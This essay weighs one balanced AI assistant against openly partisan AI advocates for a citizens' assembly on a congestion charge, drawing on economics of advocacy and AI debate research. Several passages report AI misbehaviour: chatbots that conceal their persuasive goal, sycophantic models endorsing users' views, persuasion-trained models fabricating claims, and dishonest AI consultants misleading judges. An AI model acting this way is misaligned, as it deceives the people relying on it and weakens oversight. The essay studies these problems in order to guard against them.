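# Partisan AI advocates or one balanced assistant: which better serves collective deliberation

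## The two designs and how to compare them

Town councils, committees and citizens' assemblies can now consult AI systems while they deliberate. Whoever supplies the system can choose between two broad designs: a single assistant that tries to be fair to every side, or a set of AI advocates that each openly argue for a position. People faced this kind of choice before AI. A court can appoint its own expert or hear experts brought by the two parties, and a country can get its news from a public broadcaster or from newspapers that follow a party line.

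A congestion charge is a good test case because people disagree about both the facts and the fairness of it. mySociety's *Greater Cambridge Citizens' Assembly on Congestion, Air Quality and Public Transport* describes an assembly of 53 people from Cambridge and its commuter belt who met over two weekends in 2019 to consider how the area should cut traffic, clean its air and improve its buses and trains. Drivers in Oxford paid a £5 congestion charge to pass any of six points in the centre from October 2025 until September 2026, when Oxfordshire County Council's *Traffic Filters Trial* replaced it.

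An assembly like the Cambridge one could try each design in turn while deciding whether to recommend a charge like the Oxford one. On the first weekend, the members share one balanced assistant. When a shopkeeper asks whether trade will suffer, the assistant reports what happened to shops in other towns with a charge and explains why traders worry and why supporters think the worry is overblown, without taking a side. On the second weekend, the organisers switch to two open advocates, labelled "for" and "against". The first argues that buses will run on time once there are fewer cars, and the second argues that a nurse on night shifts has no bus to catch and will pay £5 to get to work. The organisers could add a third advocate for the villages outside the boundary. Much of the information is the same on both weekends, but the designs differ in who picks out the points that matter and whether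 anything in the room challenges weak ones.

### How many voices, and whose side they are on

People comparing these designs merge two questions: how many AIs the members hear from, and whether the members know which side each one is on.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about the number of personas an interface presents. It contrasts today's chatbots, which talk through one default personality, with "multi-persona" interfaces, which show the user several characters at once, each with its own opinions or expertise. The paper is a literature review and a proposal, so it does not test the idea, but its list of design choices is useful here. On that list, the number of personas is a separate choice from how the interface labels them (by name, colour, role or ideology).

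Disclosing a chatbot's persuasive goal can reduce its influence even when people hear from only one chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that was instructed to argue for a policy using facts, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Only the notice on the screen varied. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no notice, and by about the same amount, 13.1 points, with a label identifying the chatbot as AI, which nearly everyone had worked out anyway. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the stance it would argue for, support rose by 6.3 points.

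The notice also told that last group that the advocate had been ordered to conceal its goal, so they were not quite dealing with an open advocate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their design cannot separate the effect of the stance from the effect of the concealment. An advocate that introduces itself as one might lose less of its influence.

The main designs fall on the two axes as follows.

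| Design | Voices | What the members know about stance |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced assistant: presents all sides fairly and favours none | One | There is no side to declare, if the system works as intended |
| Hidden advocate: argues one side while appearing neutral | One | Nothing |
| Open advocate: argues one side and tells its users so | One, alone or alongside others | The side it argues |
| Debate pair: argue opposite answers before a person who judges | Two | Both sides |
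| Advocate panel: each member has a different position | Three or more | Each position, if the organisers label them |
| Adversarial collaboration: opponents jointly state what they disagree about and what evidence would settle it | Two or more | Each position, and where exactly they part |

A single, openly partisan advocate with no opponent serves an assembly poorly. Researchers who study AI debate usually compare debate with a similar arrangement called "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time.

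A member of the assembly could not tell the table's first two designs apart, because a balanced assistant and a hidden advocate both speak in an even tone and mention the other side. The member would need to know what the system left out, which is what people consult it to learn. The table also has no row for a design with many voices and no honest disclosure. Ghosh and colleagues warn about interfaces that look plural but that their makers have engineered to nudge users toward one conclusion. They regard this as more sophisticated manipulation than a single slanted chatbot. For example, four personas, a nurse, a shopkeeper, a cyclist and an economist, could argue for an hour and all end up supporting the charge. If we judged the panel only by its number of voices, we would give it full marks.

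### One model that argues any side on request

Most large language models can do both jobs. Researchers on "pluralistic alignment", the effort to make AI serve people with different values, call the two modes Overton-pluralistic and steerable. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines an Overton-pluralistic model as one that gives all the reasonable perspectives on a subject. (The Overton window is the range of opinions a public treats as acceptable.) A steerable model takes up whichever perspective the situation calls for. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates the first kind by whether it covers the positions people actually hold, and the second by how faithfully it represents the perspective it was given.

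So the two advocates on the second weekend may well be one model given two sets of instructions. Ghosh and colleagues treat this as the normal arrangement for personas. It is cheap and makes the sides equally skilled. But any argument the model never learned will be missing from both speeches, and two fluent, sharply opposed cases can leave everyone thinking they have heard every argument. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* makes the general point that many different answers do not guarantee that the positions people hold are covered.

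The result depends on who makes the request. If the organisers ask for both sides and put them before everyone, the result is a debate pair. If each member asks privately, the shopkeeper may ask only for the case against the charge and get a very good one. Some steering happens without a request. *Reflections and New Directions* counts personalization, where a developer steers the model toward a particular user's values, as a form of steerable pluralism. Sycophantic chatbots, which tell users what they want to hear, already do something similar. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Myra Cheng and others which found that these chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50% more than other people did, and that users trusted them more for it. On the grid above, such a chatbot is a hidden advocate for the user.

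### What would count as doing better

To judge which weekend went better, the organisers could measure the members' accuracy, calibration and knowledge. Accuracy applies only to questions of fact, such as whether traffic will fall or what happened to shop takings, and not to whether the nurse should pay as much as a commuter with a bus stop outside the door. Calibration is how well members' confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated member who feels 80% sure is right about four times in five. The organisers could measure knowledge with a quiz on the scheme and each side's reasons.

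Other outcomes concern where the members end up. Opinion shift is the change in a person's stated view from before to after, for better or worse. Polarization is how far apart the views are, measured by their overall spread or by the gap between the averages of two camps. Diversity of arguments is the range of distinct considerations that are raised in the assembly and appear in the final report. Trust is whether members believe the system and would use it again. Legitimacy is whether townspeople who were not there, especially those who lose by the decision, accept that the assembly reached it fairly.

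These measures can conflict, as Oxford's congestion charge shows. The county council had promised monthly data on the charge, including figures on how businesses were faring. Highways News' *Oxfordshire’s Gant apologises for congestion charge data errors* reports that the council later confirmed that its footfall and spending figures were wrong, and that Andrew Gant, the councillor in charge of transport, apologised and blamed an outside supplier. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes an AI "expert on tap" that could draw on a pre-vetted set of balanced, trustworthy information, and a sensible organiser would include official statistics in that set. If the first weekend had used the council's figures in this way, every member would have gone home with the same wrong number. Polarization might have been low and trust high, but accuracy would have been poor, and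 calibration worse because nobody had been given a reason to doubt the figures.

An advocate briefed by the traders might have challenged the figures if the error hurt the traders' case. If the error helped them, the advocate would have had every reason to leave it for the other side to find. The dispute over the data might also have left the members better informed but more divided and less inclined to believe anyone, so it is not obvious which weekend an organiser should prefer.

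Trust is particularly hard to interpret on its own. One resident complained that Oxfordshire had misrepresented data in its consultation on the proposed charge, and had lost confidence in the council's decisions as a result. In *Oxfordshire County Council (25 021 071)* (2026), the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman declined to investigate because the injustice was not significant enough, so the decision does not establish whether the complaint was right. The resident's loss of trust could therefore be a failure of communication, if the data were sound, or good judgment, if they were not.

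Opinion shift is the most tempting measure because it only requires asking the same question twice, but it is the least informative about merit. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had the same instructions and arguments to draw on in all three groups, yet judged by opinion shift, it performed twice as well when people did not know what it was trying to do.

An absence of shift does not show that a system is balanced either. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, consider an AI that never persuades anyone on political questions and call it pathological, because it would have to hide exactly the facts most likely to change the user's mind. An average shift of zero can also occur when many people change their views. Suppose 20 of 53 members move 20 points toward the charge, 20 move 20 points away from it, and the rest stay put. The average shift is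 zero whether the movers started in the middle and split the assembly in two, or started at opposite ends and brought it close to agreement.

Calling the second of those results the good one is itself a choice. The neutrality rules in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) forbid an AI assistant from arguing for or against the policy under discussion, praising a participant's stance, or trying to make the participant less extreme, though participants may still become more moderate on their own.

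### Mill's believers and the common source

The classic argument for hearing advocates comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which gives four grounds for free discussion. A silenced opinion may be true. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth, which only "the collision of adverse opinions" is likely to supply. Even a wholly true opinion, if nobody contests it, becomes a prejudice that people hold without knowing the reasons for it. Eventually they no longer understand what it means.

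None of this yet rules out a balanced assistant, which could recite the opposing opinions. Mill's next argument is a stronger objection. He argued that it is not enough to hear the other side's arguments from one's own teachers, in the teachers' words and with refutations attached. People must hear them from "persons who actually believe them" and who do their utmost for them, or they will never feel how strong a difficulty those arguments pose. An assistant that gives each side a paragraph and ends with a sentence about trade-offs presents the arguments much as those teachers do.

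But Mill supports AI advocates less than this suggests. An AI system arguing an assigned position is not a believer in Mill's sense. It is closer to a skilful devil's advocate, or to a contrivance that presses the difficulties of a question on a learner as a "dissentient champion, eager for his conversion" would. *On Liberty* allows these substitutes where real opponents are lacking. A congestion charge has real opponents, so on Mill's reasoning the assembly should invite the shopkeepers before it sets up a machine to speak for them. Mill also thought that the gravest offences in controversy were to argue sophistically, suppress facts and misrepresent the opposite opinion, and that people mostly commit them in good faith. An AI advocate's operator can deliberately instruct it to commit them. And Mill thought that the people who really know a subject are those who have attended "equally and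 impartially to both sides", which a balanced assistant is meant to help people do.

Stray and colleagues make the case for a common source among people who no longer believe the same things. Drawing on the theory and practice of mediation, they argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides willing to trust and use the same source. They therefore define a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from opposing groups while keeping the groups' approval equal. In their view, one AI source that everybody trusts is better than several conflicting sources that hostile groups each trust separately. They concede that people may approve of answers that aren't true. They hope people will mark down misleading arguments and so push the answers toward accuracy, but this still needs testing. They also don't want every AI to be neutral. They accept that there are good arguments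 for AI built for advocacy, and mention that a mediator with close ties to one party can sometimes settle a conflict, which suggests that an openly partisan AI could still be widely trusted.

Much of the disagreement depends on what each listener hears. The danger Stray and colleagues describe arises when each camp hears only its own advocate. In an assembly, the same 53 people hear both advocates, so the worry applies far more to a market in partisan chatbots than to the second weekend. Mill's complaint about teachers also applies most when members hear only the balanced assistant.

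European media policy has long had terms for the two arrangements. The European Court of Human Rights, in *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), cites a discussion paper by Miklós Haraszti, a former media freedom representative of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe. "External pluralism" means many outlets that each express a different point of view, and "internal pluralism" means a range of views within one outlet. According to a Council of Europe study, internal pluralism came first, in public broadcasting. The study describes the aim of a public sphere as a common space of facts and viewpoints that democratic decisions depend on for their legitimacy. Haraszti thought a democracy needs both kinds of pluralism to be working. He justified imposing balance on each outlet by the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, which meant that not everyone who wanted a channel could have one. AI voices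 are not scarce in this way, since organisers may need little more than a second set of instructions to add a second advocate. But the members have only two weekends, and every extra voice gives them more to weigh in that time.

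## When competing advocates bring out the truth

Since the 1980s, economists have studied when a decision maker can rely on people who want a particular decision. Suppose, for example, that ten facts bear on whether a congestion charge would cut traffic without hurting the shops. Six favour the charge and four count against it. An assembly that knows none of these facts thinks the chances are even.

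The simplest way to add up the facts is in log-odds. A claim with probability p has odds of p/(1−p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so an even chance has log-odds of 0. If the facts are independent, a person can add a weight for each one and convert the total L back into a probability with p = 1/(1+e^−L). In this example, each favourable fact has a weight of +0.5, meaning it is about 1.65 times as likely to turn up if the charge works as if it doesn't, and each unfavourable fact has a weight of −0.5.

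| What the assembly hears | Total log-odds | Probability that the charge works |
|---|---|---|
| All ten facts | +3.0 − 2.0 = +1.0 | 0.73 |
| Only the six favourable facts | +3.0 | 0.95 |
| Only the four unfavourable facts | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Two facts from each side | +1.0 − 1.0 = 0 | 0.50 |
| All ten facts and one unrebutted false claim worth −1.0 | +1.0 − 1.0 = 0 | 0.50 |

A lone advocate for the charge can take the assembly to 0.95 without saying anything untrue. Hearing two facts from each side produces false balance, where opposing cases get equal space although the evidence for them is unequal. A balanced assistant can cause this by writing two bullet points per side, and an organiser can cause it by giving two advocates five minutes each. The single false claim does the same damage even though the assembly has heard everything.

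### What silence gives away

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision maker can rely entirely on evidence from people with a stake in the result. In their model, advocates can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

Suppose the members know that the lone advocate favours the charge and that it holds ten facts. If it shows them six, a sceptical member assumes that the other four are unfavourable and arrives at 0.73, the correct answer. The assumption is right because the advocate shows every fact that helps its case, since the sceptic would count any hidden fact against the charge. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that a decision maker this sophisticated and well informed may not need competing advocates.

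*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. A sceptical buyer would wonder about the charts the salesman didn't bring.

This inference fails if the members don't know how many facts there are. If an advocate shows six facts and could plausibly have found only six, they can't tell whether it is withholding others. Its track record may not help them much either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model argues assigned positions on questions about science, logic and probability. It distinguishes an assistant that is always unhelpful, which people could learn to treat as a cue without looking closely at its claims, from one with a mixed record, which offers no such cue. An open advocate will usually have a mixed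 record, since whoever assigns its side does so without regard to the truth.

Now suppose the members are naive and just add up whatever they hear. If the organisers bring in an advocate against the charge, one side presents its six facts, the other presents its four, and the members reach 0.73 without suspecting anybody. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can reduce the decision maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication.

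They also found that competition is not always enough to lead an unsophisticated judge to the right decision. Suppose an eleventh fact is that new bus lanes would clear the roads as well as a charge would. The council's advocate wants the revenue, and the traders' advocate wants to keep the parking bays that the lanes would replace, so neither mentions it. Naive members are safe only if, whenever they are heading for the wrong decision, at least one advocate prefers the right one and can prove the case for it.

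### Who goes looking for the evidence

Milgrom and Roberts's advocates already have their evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) asks how to get someone to look for it. In the model, as Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) describe it in *Sequential Advocacy*, a decision maker can move in one direction, move in the other, or keep the status quo. There may be a good reason for each move, and looking for either one takes an investigator some effort. The decision maker moves if hard evidence turns up for only one direction, and keeps the status quo if it turns up for both or neither. Outsiders can't verify effort or evidence, so a contract can tie the investigator's pay only to the decision.

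Suppose a single investigator can search for evidence on each side of a question. Each search takes £100 of effort and succeeds with probability 0.4, and the investigator gets a bonus if the decision maker moves in either direction. Searching one side earns the bonus with probability 0.4. Searching both raises this only to 0.48, because evidence on one side cancels evidence on the other. The bonus would have to be £1,250 to make the second search worthwhile, and the investigator would then expect to collect £600 for £200 of effort. If each search succeeded half the time, the second search would add nothing to the chance of a bonus, so no bonus would be large enough.

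With two advocates, the decision maker can pay each one only when the decision is in its favour. An advocate wins when it finds evidence and its opponent doesn't, which happens with probability 0.24. A bonus of about £417 therefore covers each advocate's effort on average, and the decision maker pays an average of £200 for both searches, which is what they cost.

Developers train chatbots on rewards, which can create much the same incentives as bonuses. If a developer rewarded a research assistant whenever users came away with a clear recommendation, an assistant that had found a good reason for the charge would gain little by finding one against it. A developer might avoid this by rewarding thoroughness directly. However, *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that pay for the information provided as well as the decision, and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial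 agents.

Che and Kartik (2009) found in *Opinions as Incentives* that an adviser whose opinion is further from the decision maker's has more reason to gather information but reveals less of what it finds. This withholding makes an opposing advocate important.

It also matters whether the advocates search at the same time or in turn. Beniers and colleagues show that once one advocate has found evidence, its opponent can at best force a draw, so the decision maker has to pay for draws to keep the opponent searching. Having the advocates search in turn is cheaper, but it takes longer or gathers less. Government budgets often work this way, with the spending ministries making their case before the finance ministry looks for cuts.

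Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared hearing two opposed parties with having an arbitrator investigate alone, which is the closest thing in these models to a balanced assistant. Shin showed that hearing the parties works strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because an arbitrator who hears both can place the burden of proof on one of them.

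Suppose, to simplify, that the charge is equally likely to help or hurt the shops. If it helps, the council can prove it with probability 0.9. If it hurts, the traders can prove it with probability 0.5. When neither side has proof, the arbitrator should rule against the council, because a council with a good case could nearly always prove it. The arbitrator is then wrong only when the charge helps and the council lacks proof, which happens 5% of the time. If the arbitrator instead investigates alone, discovers the truth with probability 0.7 (the average of 0.9 and 0.5) and otherwise guesses, the error rate is 15%.

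The advantage disappears in this simplified case if the two sides are equally well informed, because silence from both is then not evidence for either. Two AI advocates built on one model and briefed with the same documents would be roughly equally well informed. Shin (1996), an earlier version of the paper, attributes the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, which is not true of the arbitrator's own information.

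Other economists are less sure that competing advocates work better. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) model an adversarial court that decides by the difference between the two sides' most favourable evidence, and an inquisitorial court that averages a sample of the evidence. They find that neither always does better. In the ten-fact example, every fact has the same strength, so a judge who compared only the best fact from each side would end up at 0.50.

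### When another persuader adds information

A persuader may also be able to choose what anyone finds out. In "Bayesian persuasion", a theory Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the persuader designs a study and commits to publishing the result, whatever it is.

Suppose the charge has a 30% chance of working and the assembly will recommend it if the chance reaches 50%. A lone supporter designs a study that always comes out well if the charge works, and comes out well three times in seven if it doesn't. The study has a 60% chance of a good result, and a good result means the charge has exactly a 50% chance of working. The assembly therefore recommends the charge 60% of the time, twice as often as it should, even though its members reason correctly.

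The supporter's strategy stops working if an opponent can commission a further study. When the assembly thinks the charge has a 50% chance of working, any bad news is enough to make it reject the charge, so the opponent commissions a study that shows conclusively whether the charge works. The assembly then recommends the charge only when it works. A second supporter would have had no reason to commission that study, because more information could only make the assembly less likely to recommend the charge.

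*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) proved that adding persuaders, or making their interests more opposed, cannot reduce the information revealed and tends to increase it. In the paper's model, each persuader can add to what the others reveal but cannot take anything away, so they keep adding information until nobody wants to reveal more. But Li and Norman (2018) showed that an extra persuader can leave the decision maker with less information if the persuaders move in turn, if they can't correlate their evidence with one another's, or if they randomise. AI advocates in a debate usually speak in turn, so the guarantee may not apply to them.

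Even where competition helps, it may not bring out all the information senders have. *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), a laboratory experiment with the same title as the theory paper, found that two senders revealed more than one sender did and that the receiver earned more as a result. The two senders still stopped short of full disclosure. In the model of *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each sender discloses more as rivals join, but discloses everything only in the limit of infinitely many senders.

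Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply this approach to AI. They imagine a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each of which wants good treatment but also favours the drugs of the company behind it. If every relevant company has an AI in the market, the biases cancel out in the average. More generally, they require that some weighted sum of the AIs' utilities, with no negative weights, comes within a small error ε of the user's own utility. (A utility is a number for how good each outcome is for someone.)

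In one version of Collina and colleagues' game, the user tries all the AIs and then picks the most useful. They prove that in equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with a single perfectly aligned AI. Suppose the user did worse than that. Any provider could then win the user over by offering what the perfectly aligned AI would offer. If no provider wants to, each must like the current outcome at least as much as the one the perfectly aligned AI would produce. But the user's interests are nearly a weighted sum of the providers' interests, so the user would have to like the current outcome about as much too, which contradicts the assumption.

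They also tested whether such a weighted sum is likely to exist. With 100 simulated AI personas, the best weighted sum had about 52% less error than the best single persona on moral judgments, and more than 70% less on film ratings. A simple average did poorly, and on film ratings it was worse than the best single persona.

These competing AIs approach the standard of one perfectly aligned adviser, which is in effect an ideal balanced assistant, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer advocates to that ideal. The result is useful to people who can't get a perfectly aligned assistant or can't tell whether they have one. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), a follow-up that covers many users, argues that providers competing for each user separately have to reveal full information to win that user, even though each conversation is private.

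### Where AI advocates break the assumptions

Milgrom and Roberts's advocates, like Dewatripont and Tirole's, cannot forge evidence, but language models can. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for shifting a listener's beliefs. Against a stubborn listener, one model's average shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86. In one set of test games, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. This reward closely resembles the bonus in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, which worked because advocates could earn it only by finding real evidence.

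An opponent can at least challenge a false claim. If the members believe the rebuttal of the −1.0 claim, they return to 0.73. If they can't tell who is right and give the claim half its weight, they reach 0.62. Formal results on AI debate (see the next section) depend heavily on whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

Naive members also need the advocates to be equally skilled. If the supporter conveys all six of its facts and a weaker opponent conveys only two of its four, the members end up at 0.88. In the courts, such gaps are partly due to money. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, note that each party's wealth limits what it can spend on investigation under the adversarial procedure, which can produce large inequalities. An organiser who runs both advocates on the same model removes most of this gap, but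 it returns if a developer's lobby brings its own, better-funded system to the assembly. Sceptical members could allow for the difference, as Shin's arbitrator does, provided they know which side is weaker.

The calculations above also assume that the facts are independent. Suppose two of the six favourable facts come from the same traffic survey, described once as shorter queues and once as faster buses. There are then only five separate favourable facts and the right answer is 0.62, but members who count the survey twice will still say 0.73. Two advocates built on the same model can also share its mistakes, which neither will then correct.

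The judge also needs time. If the members can take in only five facts, giving each side two of them produces the false balance of 0.50. Someone who knew all ten could choose five in the right proportion, three for and two against, and bring the members to 0.62, which is less confident than 0.73 but on the correct side of even. Neither advocate has an incentive to choose the facts this way, so the organisers or a balanced assistant would have to do it.

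An interest may also have no advocate. Collina and colleagues' condition requires that some weighting of the advocates' interests match the members' interests. If the members care about traffic, shop takings and night workers, but the two advocates care only about traffic and takings, no weighting will achieve this, however well both argue. A third advocate for the villages helps the nurse on night shifts only if that advocate has some reason to care about late buses.

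### What a balanced assistant needs instead

A balanced assistant doesn't need an equally skilled opponent, an advocate for every interest, or members who can draw conclusions from what is left unsaid. It can also save members time by choosing and weighing the facts for them. But its facts must still be true, and it must notice when two of them are really the same fact. Members also depend on its good faith and competence.

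Even a small departure from good faith can do a lot of harm when the members can't check what the assistant tells them. Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled this as "cheap talk", in which an informed adviser can send any message without penalty. Suppose the assistant knows how good the charge is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and wants the members' estimate to be 0.1 higher than the truth. If the members know this, it can credibly tell them only whether the value is above or below 0.3, because they would discount any finer claim as exaggeration. If it wants their estimate to be 0.25 too high, it can't credibly tell them anything. Members who don't know about the bias would believe the exaggeration.

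Language models may be more honest than Crawford and Sobel's self-interested adviser. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark, tests this by giving models information the user lacks and a payoff that differs from the user's, then comparing how much they reveal with the most their theory allows. It also varies whether the instructions emphasise honesty or the payoff.

Even an honest assistant can overlook facts. If it misses two of the six favourable facts, it will report four on each side and a probability of 0.50. Without an advocate for the charge, nobody has a particular reason to look for the other two.

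## AI debate before a human judge

AI safety researchers have studied opposing AI advocates since 2018 under the name "debate". Unlike the economists, they set out to train AI systems to answer truthfully when the questions are too hard for the trainers to check the answers.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for two AI agents and a human judge. Both agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge picks the agent that gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each agent only for winning. After training, users can take an agent's first answer without watching a debate. The goal is therefore a single assistant that people can trust, and the opponent's role is to help train it.

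"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, advising a person on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, rather than compare Alaska and Bali on everything that matters.

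The scheme depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this claim holds, a lying agent will usually lose to one that points out the lie, and training will push both agents toward honesty. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting.

The judge may be able to settle a dispute about a long sum by checking only one entry. Suppose Alice says that takings at 1,024 shops rose by £2 million in total after the congestion charge began, when they rose by £1 million. The judge can't audit every shop, but Alice has to say how much of the rise came from each half of them. If her total is false, at least one of those two figures is also false. Her opponent, Bob, picks a false one, Alice splits it again, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single shop, whose books the judge can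 read. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers.

Irving and colleagues describe the power of debate using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H(q, x) = 1 mean that the judge says yes to question q after hearing statement x. A single adviser can help with any question where yes is the correct answer exactly when H(q, x) = 1 for some x. These questions make up the class NP, whose answers are easy to check even if they are hard to find. In a debate, the first debater, Alice, needs an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y that her opponent, Bob, could make. Each further turn adds another "for some" or "for every". With perfect play and enough turns, debate can settle any problem in the larger class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They offer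 this only as an analogy, since human judges aren't algorithms.

"AI safety via debate" reports one experiment, which involved no people. Two programs, one honest and one lying, saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing a total of six of its pixels to an image classifier acting as judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time with a debate in which the lying program had to name its false digit in advance. Without this requirement, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time.

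Both agents in the original game may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. In the assembly's second weekend and most of the experiments below, however, the organisers assign the sides.

### Lies that are too long to refute

Bob wins the argument about shop takings because he can always find a false half. But if Alice presents a traffic model with a thousand linked assumptions, one of which is wrong, Bob may know that the forecast is wrong without being able to find the faulty assumption. The judge then sees a long argument in which nobody can point to a flaw, and Alice wins. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) credits Barnes with pointing out this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020.

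The 2018 proposal avoided the problem by assuming enormous computing power. Its honest debater had to be able to simulate an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains this requirement and presents protocols that need far fewer steps but work for a more limited class of problems.

Li and colleagues designed a protocol in which fragile arguments lose. One debater, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Her opponent, Bob, can either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims, in which case Alice loses at once, or dispute one of them. If he disputes one, they repeat the process with that claim, and continue until they reach a claim that the judge can settle directly.

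Their example concerns published papers, but towns work just as well. Suppose everyone agrees that a charge is safe for shops if shops did fine in most of the 99 towns that have tried one, and Alice says they did fine in 66. If the charge fails this test, shops did fine in at most 49 towns, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 are false examples. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a false example, and ten such checks would find one about 95% of the time. If Alice claims only 50 towns, a single false example could overturn the conclusion and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so Alice loses for making such a fragile claim.

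Li and colleagues proved that honesty is then each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on the same problems if it uses human judgment only for verdicts. However, the protocol prevents some true arguments from winning. If shops did fine in exactly 50 of the 99 towns, Alice's argument would be true, but she could not win with it.

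### When only the debaters have read the story

Early tests with people gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered two-choice questions about science fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. Human debaters, mostly from a university debating team, had read the story, argued for opposite answers and could show the judge short verified quotations. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned one expert, who argued for the right answer half the time.

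Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies where the judge was wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest expert. When GPT-4 took over as the expert, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted little useful evidence and defended wrong answers so badly that judges did better when it argued for one.

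AI debaters soon improved. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two main results from 2024. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who couldn't see the source text, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when AI judges could see everything the debaters could, they did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly.

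Much of debate's early success may therefore have come from hiding the story from the judge. The debaters supplied passages that the judge needed, and a balanced assistant that had read the story could have done the same.

### Judges with beliefs of their own

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear. Members of an assembly arrive with opinions about the topic, unlike a judge asked about a story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These people judged whether claims about the disease were true or false, and the researchers scored their answers against published research.

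In each session, a judge gave a verdict and a confidence level, went through three rounds with the AI, and then answered again. In 448 sessions, one copy of GPT-4o argued "true" and another argued "false". In another 448, a single copy acted as a consultant. Every copy had reference sources to cite.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
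| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points, while consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptical judges somewhat better. Debate's final advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones. Rahman and colleagues report that the difference for sceptical judges was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). One of their chart captions gives p < 0.01 for it, but with about 220 sessions on each side, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

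Mainstream judges became less accurate mostly because the consultant talked them out of correct answers. They abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of their debates. But among judges who began confident and wrong, consultancy corrected more than debate did (41.9% compared with 33.3%), although this difference could also be due to chance.

Debate also improved judges' calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so those who heard a consultant would have scored better by always saying 50%.

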